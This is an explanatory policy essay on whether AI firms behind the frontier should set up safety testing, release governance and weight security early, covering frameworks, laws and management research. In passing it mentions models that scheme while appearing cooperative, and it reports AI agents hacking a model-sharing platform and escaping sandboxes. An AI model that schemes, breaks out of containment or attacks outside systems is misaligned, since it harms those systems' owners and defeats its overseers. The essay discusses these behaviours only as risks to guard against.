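# Whether AI firms should build safety processes before their models require them

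## What safety processes are and when a model requires them

In AI development, a safety process is a standing arrangement of people, procedures and authority for finding and reducing the risks of a company's models. It differs from a single safeguard, such as a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents. The leading developers run several safety processes. They employ staff to test each new model for dangerous abilities, give a committee or an executive a say over its release, and protect the trained model against theft.

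Many other companies train general-purpose models. A sub-frontier developer is one whose best models are less capable than the strongest in the world at the time. If such a company has a written policy on dangerous abilities and its latest model tests below every danger level in it, the policy requires nothing more. But the company's next model will probably be stronger. It can hire testers, appoint a release committee and harden its servers now, while there is little for them to catch, or it can spend the money elsewhere and build these safety processes when a model requires them.

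Lead time and warning time both affect that decision. Lead time is the time from deciding to build a process until the process works. Warning time is the time from the first credible sign that the company will need the process until it does need it. A company that can count on more warning time than lead time can wait to start building it.

### What the work consists of

The *Safety & Security Chapter* gives a detailed public account of what these processes need. It is part of a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The chapter is aimed at the makers of the most advanced models, so a smaller company can read it as a description of fully developed processes.

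An evaluation team tests models for dangerous abilities and checks how well the safeguards hold. Day to day, its members run sets of questions and tasks against the newest version of a model, read the transcripts and repair the test software. Some tests need human subjects, such as uplift trials, in which one group of novices attempts the steps of a dangerous task with the model's help and another group without it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and ran a public biology benchmark.

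A low score is hard to interpret because the model may be weak, or it may have refused the question, lacked a tool it needed or been affected by a bug in the test. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. Under the Commission's chapter, testers should use the version with the fewest safety restrictions and match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days of testing for most risks and methods. Suitable testers have a doctorate or equivalent experience, have designed a widely used test, or have worked for three years in a relevant field. Outside evaluators should also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already passed or an early search finds nobody qualified.

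Safety processes matter even to a company that thinks it doesn't need them. The claim that a model is below every threshold depends on test results, so a company without competent testers, in-house or external, has little basis for making it.

A governance body is a committee, officer or board group with a defined role in deciding whether the company trains or releases a model. Its members read the evaluation reports, sometimes ask for more testing, make or veto the release decision, and record their reasons. Between releases they review incidents and revise the policy. At OpenAI, a safety advisory group also approves the threat models, accounts of how a given ability could lead to severe harm.

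Under the European Commission's chapter, four parties share this work: a board committee oversees it, the executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks they create, a separate executive with no research or product role monitors those risks, and an internal auditor or similar party checks the arrangement for the board. In a small or medium-sized company, one board member can do the overseeing. A company of any size may proceed only if it has found the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, so the body responsible for safety needs the power to delay a release, not only to give advice.

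The third process is weight security, which means protecting a model's trained parameters, or "weights", from theft. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Much of the daily work is ordinary corporate security, such as software patches, phishing filters and strong logins. The work specific to AI includes keeping a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights, encrypting the copies, setting alerts for any transfer to an unmanaged machine and limiting who can enter the data center. Before doing any of this, the company has to decide which attackers it means to stop, because defenses that stop a criminal gang may not slow an intelligence service or an employee with a password. The chapter allows a company to phase in the measures as its models become more capable.

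### Frameworks, thresholds and promises

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. One threshold in the Anthropic framework that METR examined is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has two levels, "High", which requires safeguards before the model is deployed, and "Critical", which also requires them during development.

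The underlying promise is an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguard Y will be in place. This is attractive because a company spends money on protection only when there is evidence of danger. But Y has to be ready when X arrives, which may be before the company has hired the people it needs. A published promise may help as a forcing function, meaning a commitment or deadline that makes an organization do work it would otherwise put off. The start-up Magic made a promise about process as well as safeguards, committing to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying frontier coding models.

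Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023. Sixteen agreed to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that more than half of those were published or announced in 2025. All twelve cover protections for deployed models, and eleven cover weight security. Nine have capability thresholds, and only eight have conditions for halting development. The three without thresholds, by METR's count, are Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

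Publishing a safety policy also does little to guarantee that a company will follow it. Bengio and colleagues cite research finding that AI companies kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly and did worst on securing model weights. Decoupling is a gap between an organization's formal policy and its practice, or between its practice and the policy's purpose. Critics use the term "compliance theater" for processes that produce documents and meetings but change no decisions and reduce no risk.

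### Three meanings of "require"

People who argue over whether a model "requires" a safety process often mean different things by the word. They may mean that the model has crossed the developer's own threshold, that a law applies, or that the product on sale can already do serious harm, regardless of the developer's framework or the law.

A developer's own threshold can take effect well before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger protections to new models because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic first activated its set of misuse and security safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025. A company with crude tests will reach this kind of threshold sooner, because it will lose the ability to rule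 out danger earlier.

Legal duties depend mainly on how much computing power a company uses for training and, in some places, on its revenue, both of which it can measure in advance. These are rough measures of danger. For example, a wasteful training run can use enormous computing power and produce a mediocre model.

The harm a product causes depends on what the company has connected the model to and who uses it, and much less on how the model ranks against others. Modified image generators that anyone can download have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Bengio and colleagues. An image generator can do this harm even if it can't help anyone make a weapon. Cohere's framework deals mainly with more immediate harms like this, including malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

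The dates can be far apart. In March 2027, a hypothetical company called Hollin sells hospitals an agent that reads patients' charts and enters medication orders. The model is unremarkable and scores close to zero on every weapons and hacking test in Hollin's framework. But a wrong dose can kill a patient, so from the first day of sales Hollin needs a process for catching errors.

In January 2028 Hollin trains a larger model and sells it in Europe. The training run is large enough to put Hollin under the strictest part of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, although the model still tests below every threshold. In late 2029 Hollin's engineers train a third model, using no more computing power than the second but better data and methods. This one finds and exploits software flaws well enough to cross the company's own threshold for cyberattacks. The training run is still too small for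 any of the American state laws to apply.

The order would be different for other products. A company that sold a plain chatbot outside Europe, for example, might cross its own threshold first and never reach a legal one.

### Who the law covers at the end of 2026

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models with the same two thresholds. California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps). Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a company can cross the threshold after the main training run. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than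 $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Both definitions also appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

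The EU's AI Act sets special legal duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can designate other models too (European Commission, 2025). The code of practice, which includes a safety chapter, is a voluntary way to show compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), but companies that don't sign it must still obey the Act.

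| Law | Cut-offs | Position on December 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Not yet in force; starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Not yet in force; starts January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
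| EU AI Act (safety chapter of the code as a voluntary route) | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue cut-off | Duties since August 2, 2025 |

The Commission can enforce the European duties from August 2, 2026, according to the timetable that EUbusiness published. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's law is the only one in force in the United States at the end of 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover thresholds, weight security, internal governance and the use of outside assessors, but the company decides how to organize each. Frontier developers below the law's revenue cutoff only have to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and make no false statements about catastrophic risk. The law does not require them to have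 an evaluation team, though they will struggle to report incidents if no one is looking for them.

Being behind the frontier does not by itself exempt a company. A rich company that uses 10²⁶ operations to train a disappointing model has the same duties in California as the market leader. Companies below 10²⁵ operations have the most freedom, because none of these four laws requires them to build any of the processes described here unless the Commission designates one of their models.

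For models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, the requirement depends on whether the company sells in Europe. If it does, it probably has to assess and reduce systemic risk, with simpler governance if it is small. Even then, a signatory can skip the whole security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights are free to download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The exemption could cover many sub-frontier models, since Bengio and colleagues put the best downloadable models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

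This middle group may also grow or vanish. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or find other ways to limit the duties to frontier models.

California's legislators also left the matter open. In the text that AGORA reproduces, they said they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They added that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation. From January 2027, a state department will recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

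A company that waits to build safety processes until the law requires them may have little time to do so. A signatory of the European code must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a covered model. In Illinois, from 2028, a company's duty to hire an independent auditor begins 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer.

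## The case for building early

A company may be able to write a framework in four weeks, but that isn't enough time to hire people who can test a model for weapons knowledge, or to find out whether they do it well. Advocates of building early think companies learn to test models, secure them and hold them back mostly by practicing. They want companies to practice while their models are weak, when a botched test or a bad decision does little harm.

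### Starting with a rough version

Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that AI companies should develop risk management the way they develop products. Risk management in older industries matured slowly. Reaching the same maturity in AI could take decades, and dangerous models may arrive much sooner. He wants companies to begin with something like a minimum viable product, which in software is the simplest usable version, released early and improved as its makers see what goes wrong.

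A company that built its safety processes early would publish a rough framework, run crude tests on its current model and have a committee use the results to make real release decisions. Then it would fix whatever failed.

In an earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky argued that companies discover which safety methods are practical by using them, so a company that waits also delays that discovery. He conceded that many of the tests and safeguards then in use could look ill-conceived a year or two later. He thought lawmakers might be able to turn tested practices into regulation in as little as about two years. California's governor signed SB 53 about a year after the primer appeared, so companies had less time to practice than he had allowed.

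The primer also recommends if-then commitments as a planning tool. For example, a company that expects that in three years its models could coach a novice through making a biological weapon can work backward from that date to the staff it must hire this year. Similarly, Anthropic said that under its own framework, its security, testing and other teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

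A company that prepares years ahead may prepare for the wrong danger. Karnofsky answers that many different threats call for the same protections, so strong weight security would probably help even against a risk that nobody has thought of yet. His argument applies well to security and to a committee with the power to delay a release. It applies less well to tests, since virology questions don't measure a model's ability to break into a power grid.

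Karnofsky has a personal stake in the subject. He helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, working with METR. In *What AI companies can do today to help*, on his blog Cold Takes, he disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had previously worked at OpenAI, and owned equity in both. He has since joined Anthropic, according to *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, from 80,000 Hours. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, so it probably benefits when rivals and lawmakers copy the format. His argument may still be right, but it needs support from people outside the AI industry.

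### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a powerful model or using it internally, because someone may steal the weights or an employee may misuse the model. Regulators test drugs and medical devices before they go on sale because most of the risk comes from people using them. Testing an AI model just before launch does little about theft, so METR wants companies to test earlier and to maintain security throughout development. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that safety frameworks should explicitly cover models in internal use, and that companies should test whether such a model can scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, before staff start using it.

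If METR is right, the deadline for a safety process falls during training. Suppose Hollin, the hypothetical hospital software company, sells its 2029 model to hospitals six months after training it. If Hollin has planned its security around the launch, the model, a valuable hacking tool, will be on poorly protected servers for those six months.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, makes a narrower case about security. He agrees with those who want to wait that AI companies don't yet need the strongest security, Security Level 5 (SL5). SL5 is the top level on a scale from the research organization RAND, and it aims to stop attacks by even the most capable states. But a company can't switch to SL5 on the day it needs it, because getting there in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive.

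He asks for "SL5 optionality", the ability to turn on strong security quickly. A company would do the slow preparatory work now and put off the daily burden of operating under SL5. It could start with the work that future AI systems won't speed up much. In *What AI companies should do*, also on AI Lab Watch, he suggested that companies publish a security roadmap and have the option of extreme security ready before 2027.

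This is the most economical version of the case for building early, but there is little evidence for it. Stein-Perlman says he is passing on impressions from conversations with security people and doesn't know the details of the cost or timing. He also thinks a company that adopted SL5 on its own would fall behind its competitors, so coordination is necessary. His argument is therefore much stronger for a company preparing on its own than for one paying for full protection on its own.

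Companies may get little commercial warning that they need to start. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that an AI company bears only part of the harm when someone compromises its systems. For example, if a foreign government plants a backdoor to use in a future war, the backdoor doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime.

### How pressure for output crowds out improvement

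Management research offers two reasons why a company may not be able to build a process quickly when it needs one, even if it saw the need coming. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to explain why companies so often fail to adopt methods they know to be useful. It calls the main cause the capability trap.

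In one model, output depends on how many hours people work and how much they produce per hour. Output per hour is the capability of the process, which grows as people spend time on training, maintenance and better methods, and decays when they stop.

When output falls short of the target, managers can push people to work more, which Repenning and Sterman call the Work Harder loop, or give them time to improve the process, the Work Smarter loop. Extra work raises output immediately. Improvement takes a few months to raise output if the process is simple, such as running the machines in a small workshop, and several years if it is as complex as product development.

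Once people have no spare hours left, they can only produce more by skipping improvement work. This is the Shortcuts loop, and it seems harmless at first because a machine that misses one service usually keeps running. Later the process deteriorates and output drops. Managers respond with more pressure, which leaves even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this second cycle the Reinvestment loop. It can also help the company, when a better process frees up time for further improvement, but in most of the organizations they studied it made the process worse.

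Managers have trouble noticing the trap because the pressure seems to work. In one of the paper's examples, a team needs six more hours of productive work per person each week. They gain two hours by cutting breaks and web surfing, and four by quietly dropping training and process improvement. The manager sees six extra hours, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of pressure threefold.

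Chemical plants show how cutting preventive work can raise costs later. After the 1973 oil crisis, companies cut costs. Maintenance managers still had to repair whatever broke, so they cut spending on planned maintenance, training and better equipment. More machines then broke down, which pulled mechanics away from planned work, and operators who had fallen behind became reluctant to stop a working machine for service. By 1991, Du Pont was spending 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the best companies in its industry, yet its uptime was 10–15% lower.

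To reduce breakdowns, Du Pont had to keep repairing them while also paying for the maintenance it had skipped, so results would get worse before they got better. A team built a simulation game that took employees through this period in a few hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the program by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants without it. The plants that took part may have been better run to begin with, so the comparison could overstate the program's effect.

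A BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, tried the same approach in 1994. Its maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58. Members of one Lima team had known for eight years how to stop the refinery from burning off butane. When they made the fix, it took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

For an AI company, the output is new models, and the neglected work might be repairing test software or rehearsing a response to stolen weights. In a refinery, a pump that keeps running shows up in the accounts. The benefit of the AI company's work is even harder to see, because its accounts don't record a theft that never happens.

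Repenning and Sterman also describe a company that spent millions on a new product development process with formal reviews at each stage, similar to release reviews. Its general manager wanted 50% more throughput within two years, and the company launched many new projects expecting those gains. The engineers had no time to take the training courses and worked around the new process to meet their deadlines. Managers blamed their lack of discipline. An AI company that introduces its first release review when a dangerous model is already finished and customers are waiting could expect its engineers to work around the review too, and its managers to blame them for it.

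This is good evidence that new processes fail when people have no time for them, but weaker evidence for any particular starting date. Du Pont and the Lima refinery both recovered after years of neglect, though not without losses. An AI firm that waited as long could put its model weights at risk in the meantime.

### Why twice the money doesn't halve the time

*Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) explains why even a rich company often can't make up for a late start by spending more. It compares a company's know-how to water in a leaky bathtub. The company can open the tap wider at any moment, but the level takes time to rise. The paper also illustrates the point with a joke in which a British lord tells an American visitor that a perfect lawn takes good soil, seed, watering and five centuries of upkeep.

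Building know-how quickly is subject to "time compression diseconomies". If two companies spend the same amount, one that spreads it evenly over a given period gains more know-how than one that spends it at twice the rate in half the time. Similarly, MBA students may learn less in one year than in two, even if they are taught at twice the rate. This happens because, within a fixed period, each extra dollar adds less know-how than the one before.

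Gaining the same know-how in less time can cost much more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the know-how a company gains each year equals the square root of what it spends that year. If it spends 1 unit a year for four years, it gains 4 units of know-how for 4 units of money. If it spends 2 a year for two years, it spends the same total but gains only about 2.8. To gain 4 in two years, it must spend 4 a year, or 8 in total, which is twice as much. To gain 4 in one year, it must spend 16.

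Some parts of a safety process probably can't be bought and have to develop over time. A release committee learns from releases, and if the company launches two models a year, the members get only two real decisions a year, however much it pays them. Engineers won't report their own mistakes until they have seen what happens to colleagues who do. Dierickx and Cool say the same of dealers' loyalty and customers' trust, which a company has to earn.

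A company can get other parts of a safety process quickly by hiring an experienced tester, paying outsiders to attack its network or running a public biology benchmark. Dierickx and Cool themselves say that many kinds of know-how don't have the properties they describe. Haste can even save money, as on large oil and gas projects, where companies could on average have cut their costs by building faster. A latecomer can also avoid the long build, as Canon did when it designed copiers that needed less service instead of copying Xerox's extensive service network.

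Know-how goes out of date, even at companies that build safety processes early. Repenning and Sterman note that improvements don't last as long in organizations where products and people change quickly. Both change quickly at most AI companies. A test suite from two years ago may be too easy for a current model, and its author may have left. So a company that builds early also has to maintain its processes for several years.

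A related argument is that some choices become hard to reverse. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) cites a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Adding a safety feature later is sometimes infeasible. But the figure applies to a single system, and an AI company begins a new model every few months. The figure is therefore a stronger reason to involve safety staff at the start of each model than to hire them in the company's first year.

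### Getting authority before the money arrives

Safety staff should also find it easier to win the authority to delay releases while little revenue depends on each one. When a company has three pilot customers, a release committee that asks for a month's delay annoys only a few people. Once a billion dollars of sales depend on the launch, the committee has to overcome opposition from the chief executive, investors and employees who own stock.

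Karnofsky's Cold Takes describes what a company could do before its models require safety processes. The leaders of an ordinary corporation have legal duties to its shareholders, who might sue them for holding back a dangerous but profitable model. A company can choose another legal form, such as a public benefit corporation, that gives its leaders more freedom. It can practice on hard questions it already faces, such as whether to publish a research result or which outside researchers get access to a model. It can also warn people before they join or invest that it may one day refuse to release something lucrative, so that shareholders don't first hear this when they are already angry.

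*AI safety has 12 months left*, a 2026 forum post, claims that safety-minded researchers have influence because companies need to keep them, and that they will lose it within 12 months as AI takes over more of their work and the companies sell shares to the public. Commenters objected that the post never justifies the 12-month figure. One argued that safety researchers never had such influence, because companies mainly want to please their star capabilities researchers.

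Some testimony suggests that safety staff lose influence as a company grows. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which AI risk research was appropriate to publish. This is one person's account, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

But if commercial pressure is that strong, it may also undo what safety staff won earlier. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports on a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin,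 *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Early promises seem easy to drop later, but a legal structure or a contract with an outside party may be harder to get rid of.

### Does the argument apply behind the frontier?

Most of these writers have the leading companies in mind. Karnofsky's blog post addresses companies that are advancing the state of the art or could play a major role in how people use very powerful AI. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* advises an imaginary developer to spend most of its safety resources on preparation, including extreme security, while aggressively scaling up its models. A sub-frontier developer differs from such a company in important ways.

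Hollin and OpenAI both need time to build processes, and Hollin's committee needs practice as much as OpenAI's does. But Hollin can borrow more from others. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky said that a leading company can reduce risk by developing cheap, practical safety measures that others might adopt. Where such measures exist, a later company can skip much of the trial and error, which shortens its lead time for everything except the skills and habits its own people have to develop.

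METR's argument is only partly right. A sub-frontier developer should test during training, because its next model could be more capable than it expected. The case for expensive weight security is much weaker while the weights of equally capable models are free to download, as the exemption in the European code suggests. The case becomes strong if the company's model is unusually good at one dangerous task, as Hollin's is in 2029.

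The capability trap may well be worse for companies behind the frontier. A company trying to catch up is always short of its target, so the pressure on its staff rarely lets up. Advocates of building early would say that it shouldn't wait for a quiet period, because none will come. But they need to show that the company has more time to spare now than it will later, and a start-up with eight months of cash may have less now.

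The public benefit of experimenting also shrinks as more companies publish frameworks. A dozen already exist, and one more from a company with a weaker model would probably teach others little, unless it showed how a small staff can do the work cheaply. The company itself would still learn something, but how much depends on whether practice with weak models carries over to strong ones, which neither Karnofsky's proposal nor the management research settles. A committee that approves ten harmless models in a row becomes familiar with evaluation reports but also gets into the habit of approving models.

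The political argument fits some sub-frontier developers very well. Hollin sells to hospitals for more than two years before one of its models crosses the company's threshold. If it waits until then to give anyone the power to stop a release, that person will face opposition from a sales team with signed contracts. A release committee also costs little, especially compared with a security program that has to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

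Finally, the leaders have already had to strengthen their safeguards, while a sub-frontier developer may never need to. It may run out of money, sell itself to a rival or start building on someone else's model before it trains anything dangerous. It would then have wasted whatever it spent on heavy security.

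## The case for waiting until models need it

The best arguments for waiting come mostly from discussions of other subjects, such as superhuman AI or a California bill. Applied to a company like Hollin, they offer four reasons to put off building safety processes: nobody can design safety for a system that doesn't exist, a small company can't spare the engineers, it can copy the leading companies later, and rules written early tend to address the wrong danger.

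### Safety for a machine nobody has built

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was later Meta's chief AI scientist. A forum post, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, quotes him likening worry about superhuman AI today to worrying about "turbojet engine safety in 1920". No turbojet had run by then, so engineers had no failures to study. LeCun thinks people debating the safety of superhuman AI will be in the same position until somebody has a semi-credible design.

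LeCun also has a technical reason. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain, but only after a few conceptual breakthroughs. He thinks today's language models lack real planning ability, and he works on systems that would search for the action that best meets an objective. In a 2024 interview, he said engineers could write guardrails into the objective, such as obeying humans unless that would hurt other people (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman Podcast). If the industry adopts a design like this, a company that has spent five years learning to filter a chatbot's answers may no longer be able to use much of what it learned.

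In the same interview, LeCun said turbojets became reliable through decades of fine-tuning, without any general principle of turbojet safety. He said engine makers such as General Electric have no separate safety group because the whole design effort is about safety. He expects AI to improve the same way, with engineers correcting mistakes as they go. On this view, a company needs good engineers, and a separate evaluation team would add little, even later.

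LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, a company built around his alternative to language models, so he gains if people believe these models are a dead end. He may still be right about that. But the comparison with 1920 fits only machines that nobody has built, and companies already sell models that people can test and misuse.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents. He calls them totally preventable and blames poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that are supposed to contain agents. His explanation is close to an argument for building safety processes early. To prevent these incidents, people have to test the sandbox, monitor the agents and have the authority to shut them down,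 which is a safety process even if the company calls it engineering. A company with weaker agents needs this process too, though its agents may do less damage when they escape.

LeCun's confidence also depends on companies being able to stop. In a 2023 exchange, he wrote that, at worst, engineers would fail to make advanced systems safe and so wouldn't deploy them. A commenter on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* replied that people who expect to see a threat and stop should support ways of measuring risk and institutions that can slow down when the risk is large. At Hollin, those would be an evaluation team and a release committee. The commenter thought the main disagreement was over how much warning companies will get and how reliably they would stop.

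Some of LeCun's other remarks also make waiting look less safe. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). Software is a large exception, because breaking into computers is software work. He added that developing AI is safer than building jets if there are proper safety standards, which assumes that somebody has written the standards and checks them. In the 2024 interview he said human-level AI was at least a decade away, but *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of a conference session, gives his estimate as 5 to 10 years. That isn't much time if reliable turbojets took decades.

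LeCun's argument fails for any company that already sells a working product, most clearly for one that runs agents. It is much better as advice about what not to work on. A small company has little reason to design controls for a kind of AI it isn't building, and it should hesitate before spending heavily on safeguards that work only on today's language models. Hacking tests are a better use of the money, because they measure what a system can do regardless of how it works inside.

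### What a small company gives up

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to assess a model's dangers before training it. Start-ups and their investors lobbied hard against it, largely because of the cost of complying. The governor vetoed it that September.

Bobby Franklin, who led the National Venture Capital Association, wrote in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that start-ups are typically small teams that put all their effort into developing and growing a new technology. Compliance work is therefore unusually burdensome for them. In R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, other opponents called the bill's requirements expensive and time-consuming for many AI companies. More than 140 companies signed a letter from the venture capital firm Y Combinator that also complained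 of the burden on developers, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

A voluntary process has costs too, and much of the cost is fixed. A basic process that takes four engineers would use a tenth of the engineering staff at a company with 40 engineers, and a thousandth at a company with 4,000. The company loses more than their salaries, because the people who can draw out a model's best performance are often the same people who could improve the product. If Hollin assigns its two best engineers to weapons tests on which the model scores near zero, they aren't fixing errors in the agent that enters medication orders.

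This is a serious argument, but the letters offer little evidence for it. NVCA didn't estimate the cost of compliance, but it reported that more than 850 Californian AI start-ups had raised $31 billion in 2024, or about $36 million each on average. The bill was aimed at models that cost over $100 million to train, which the average start-up couldn't have afforded on those figures. Engine (2024), a nonprofit that lobbies for start-ups, answered that computing costs would fall and that regulators might later lower the threshold to cover more companies. It also objected to the bill's heavy penalties. A voluntary process carries no penalties, and the company can choose how big to make it.

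Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, says in its safety framework that it focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today" (Cohere, 2025). It doesn't give a lack of money or its small size as the reason. It rates each harm by how likely and how severe it is in the setting where customers use the model. For example, it rates discrimination in summaries of job applicants' resumes as high on both. It considers malware unlikely, because employers usually control what their staff do with company tools, but potentially very severe.

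Cohere thinks research on catastrophic risks is still immature. It says studies of biological weapons looked at access to information but ignored the other steps an attacker must take, and didn't systematically compare models with other sources such as the internet. Uplift trials address part of this criticism if the group working without the model can search the internet.

Even so, Cohere has built several safety processes. Its staff attack its models to find weaknesses, outside firms try to break into its software packages before major releases, and its chief scientist has the final say on whether a model is ready. A company that cares only about present harms still needs people who can test, someone who can refuse a release, and decent security. Cohere is therefore a poor example for anyone arguing that firms should build nothing yet.

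Cohere is a better example for someone who wants to leave out the tests for catastrophic risks, but its approach can't detect a new danger unless somebody adds a test for it. Cohere considers a new model acceptable if testing finds no significant regressions from the models it has already launched. A model could become far better at hacking without doing worse on any test for bias or insecure code, and it would then pass. Cohere's modeling staff also run the final evaluation, whereas the European code calls for someone outside research and product to monitor the risks.

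Customers can also run Cohere's models on their own servers, where Cohere has no access to their data. Banks and governments have good reasons to want this. But it means Cohere can't watch for misuse, so it has to catch more problems in testing before release.

Pointing to present harms is thus a good reply to a company that would build no safety processes, but only a partial reply to one that would build what Cohere has. Once a company employs competent testers, having them run a few public hacking tests on each new model probably costs little. An uplift trial with human subjects and security against a foreign intelligence service each cost much more, and a small company with a weak model can reasonably put off both.

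### Copying from the leaders

Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British government collected leading developers' safety practices in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The paper said that these developers' work would also benefit organizations that are not at the frontier. Those organizations might conclude that they should wait, though the paper didn't tell them to. If OpenAI and Anthropic are paying to invent tests and safeguards, Hollin can save its money and adopt the ones that work.

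Ideas spread quickly in this industry. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that others reproduced AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months, without very detailed information. He said that knowing something is possible makes it worth investing in, and that people take knowledge with them when they change jobs. He was talking about capabilities, which companies have a strong commercial reason to copy. They have less reason to copy safety tests, although the people who write these tests are usually happy to share them.

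The paperwork takes almost no work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers sample wording for a hypothetical developer's policy, with placeholders for the rest. It draws mainly on the European code's safety chapter, and METR released it into the public domain, so anyone can reuse it without permission.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a simple model of timing that compares the time between important capability changes reaching users with the time needed to assess and respond to each one. The comparison shows what a company gains by copying another company's safety measures. Suppose Hollin releases a much stronger model every six months. If it takes nine months to develop its own tests and filters, each new model arrives before Hollin has dealt with the last one. If it can adopt another company's in two months, it has four months to spare. A company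 that is too slow isn't necessarily in danger, because its existing restrictions may already cover the new behavior, or it can delay the release until better controls are ready.

But a company that copies a test still needs someone who knows how to run it. Suppose Hollin downloads a hacking test in 2029 and its new model scores 5%. The engineer may have tested the hospital version, which refuses anything unrelated to patients. The same model might score 60% without that restriction and with access to a command line. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly says that governments need both access to the most advanced systems and the technical capacity to assess them before deployment.

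Strong security is much harder to copy. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says that stopping the most capable attackers would probably take years of concerted effort and measures far beyond what the leading companies were doing. Hollin therefore has no such defense to copy yet. Once the leaders build one, Hollin can learn from the design, but it will still have to rebuild its own servers and vet its own staff. In the meantime, holding back a release won't prevent theft.

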